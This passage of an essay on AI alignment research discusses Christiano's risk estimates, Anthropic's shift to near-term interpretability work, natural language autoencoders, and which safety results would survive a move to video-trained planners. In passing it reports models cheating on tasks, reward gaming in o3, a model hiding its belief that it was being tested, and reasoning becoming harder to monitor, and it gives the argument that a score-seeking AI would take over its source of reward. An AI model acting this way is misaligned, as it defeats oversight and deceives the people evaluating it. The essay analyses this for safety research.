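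Christiano's percentages are personal judgements, not experimental results. The experiments show models cheating to finish a task, which is far less than seizing control of a country. The connection between the two rests on the argument that a system that pursues high scores has a reason to take over whatever produces the scores, once it is capable enough to succeed. His opinion deserves weight because he has worked on this for a decade and there is little reason to suspect he dislikes the approach. It is also relevant to his old dispute with MIRI. The industry built AI in the way he thought researchers should prepare for, and they did prepare, but he still doesn't expect any one of their methods to be enough.

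### A change of priorities at Anthropic

If the dominant method favours some kinds of safety research over others, the effect should be visible in what research teams drop. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain fully how a neural network works, in terms of parts that people can understand. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early statement of this aim, which compares it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The statement expresses the hope that this might even help people anticipate safety problems in models not yet built.

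In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed focus because a complete account of how models work internally had proved difficult and the need for partial accounts had become urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Investigators also need to know what a model was "thinking" when it attacked a real computer system.

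One of the newer tools shows what the team gets in exchange. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to put its internal activity into words, and another copy to reconstruct the activity from those words. Both copies receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Lindsey does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

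The change looks sensible if time is short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full account of neural networks would take ten years and halve the risk from AI, while a good monitor would take one year and cut the risk by a tenth. If p is the chance that dangerous AI is more than ten years away, the expected reduction in risk is 0.5 × p for the full account and about 0.1 for the monitor. The full account is better only if p is above 20%. Somebody who accepts Christiano's 50% estimate for the next three years could still put p above or below 20%.

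The change can also be seen as a loss for foundational research. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar turn a year earlier, as Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Each decision may be right for the team that made it, but if every large team decides the same way, very few people are left to work on the ten-year problem. The teams may also have moved too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the main evidence that networks are hopelessly tangled. He studied an image-recognition network in which almost none of the last-layer neurons made sense. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of them became easy to interpret.

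Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and he works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also not enough to explain why the whole network made a decision. His essay shows that the older research continues at a company, and Lindsey's team is continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

The first reading explains Anthropic's decision better, since a method that has proved difficult is a poor choice when the deadline is close. But Anthropic and its competitors create that deadline by setting a pace that makes ten-year projects look pointless. A version of the diversion claim therefore holds here, though the cause is commercial speed rather than deep learning.

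### What would survive a change of method

If LeCun is right and the industry moves to planners with world models learned from video, only some of today's safety results would still apply.

| Result | What it requires | Use for a planner that learned from video |
|---|---|---|
| Secure containment | Any software | Full |
| Knowledge of reward gaming | Anything that seeks high scores | Full |
| Training from people's comparisons | A system that can learn from a score | Considerable |
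| Detectors that read internal activity | A neural network | Considerable, after retraining |
| Written principles | A system that understands language | Little, unless it includes a language model |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Reasoning in text | None |

Training from comparisons has already carried over from one kind of AI system to another. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017 and used it to train systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. Developers later applied the same idea to language models, which work very differently. Reward gaming, which researchers had illustrated with an imaginary cleaning robot, later appeared in o3 as well.

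The results that carry over best to other methods concern goals and scores, as agent-foundations researchers would have predicted. Their own work would still apply after almost any change of method because it never depended on one, but for the same reason developers have learned little from it about how to train a particular system.

It is harder to say how much interpretability research depends on deep learning. A purely symbolic system would require little of it, but Cammarata found similar order in networks for images and for language, so the general approach may work on any large neural network. However, testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it works on their unpublished designs.

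The greatest loss from a shift away from language models would be the advantages specific to them, which made alignment easier than people expected in 2016. A planner trained on video, with no language model attached, could not read a list of principles and would leave no written reasoning for a monitor to check. Its designers would have to express what they care about as numerical penalties, which has the old problem that the system disregards anything they forget to include.
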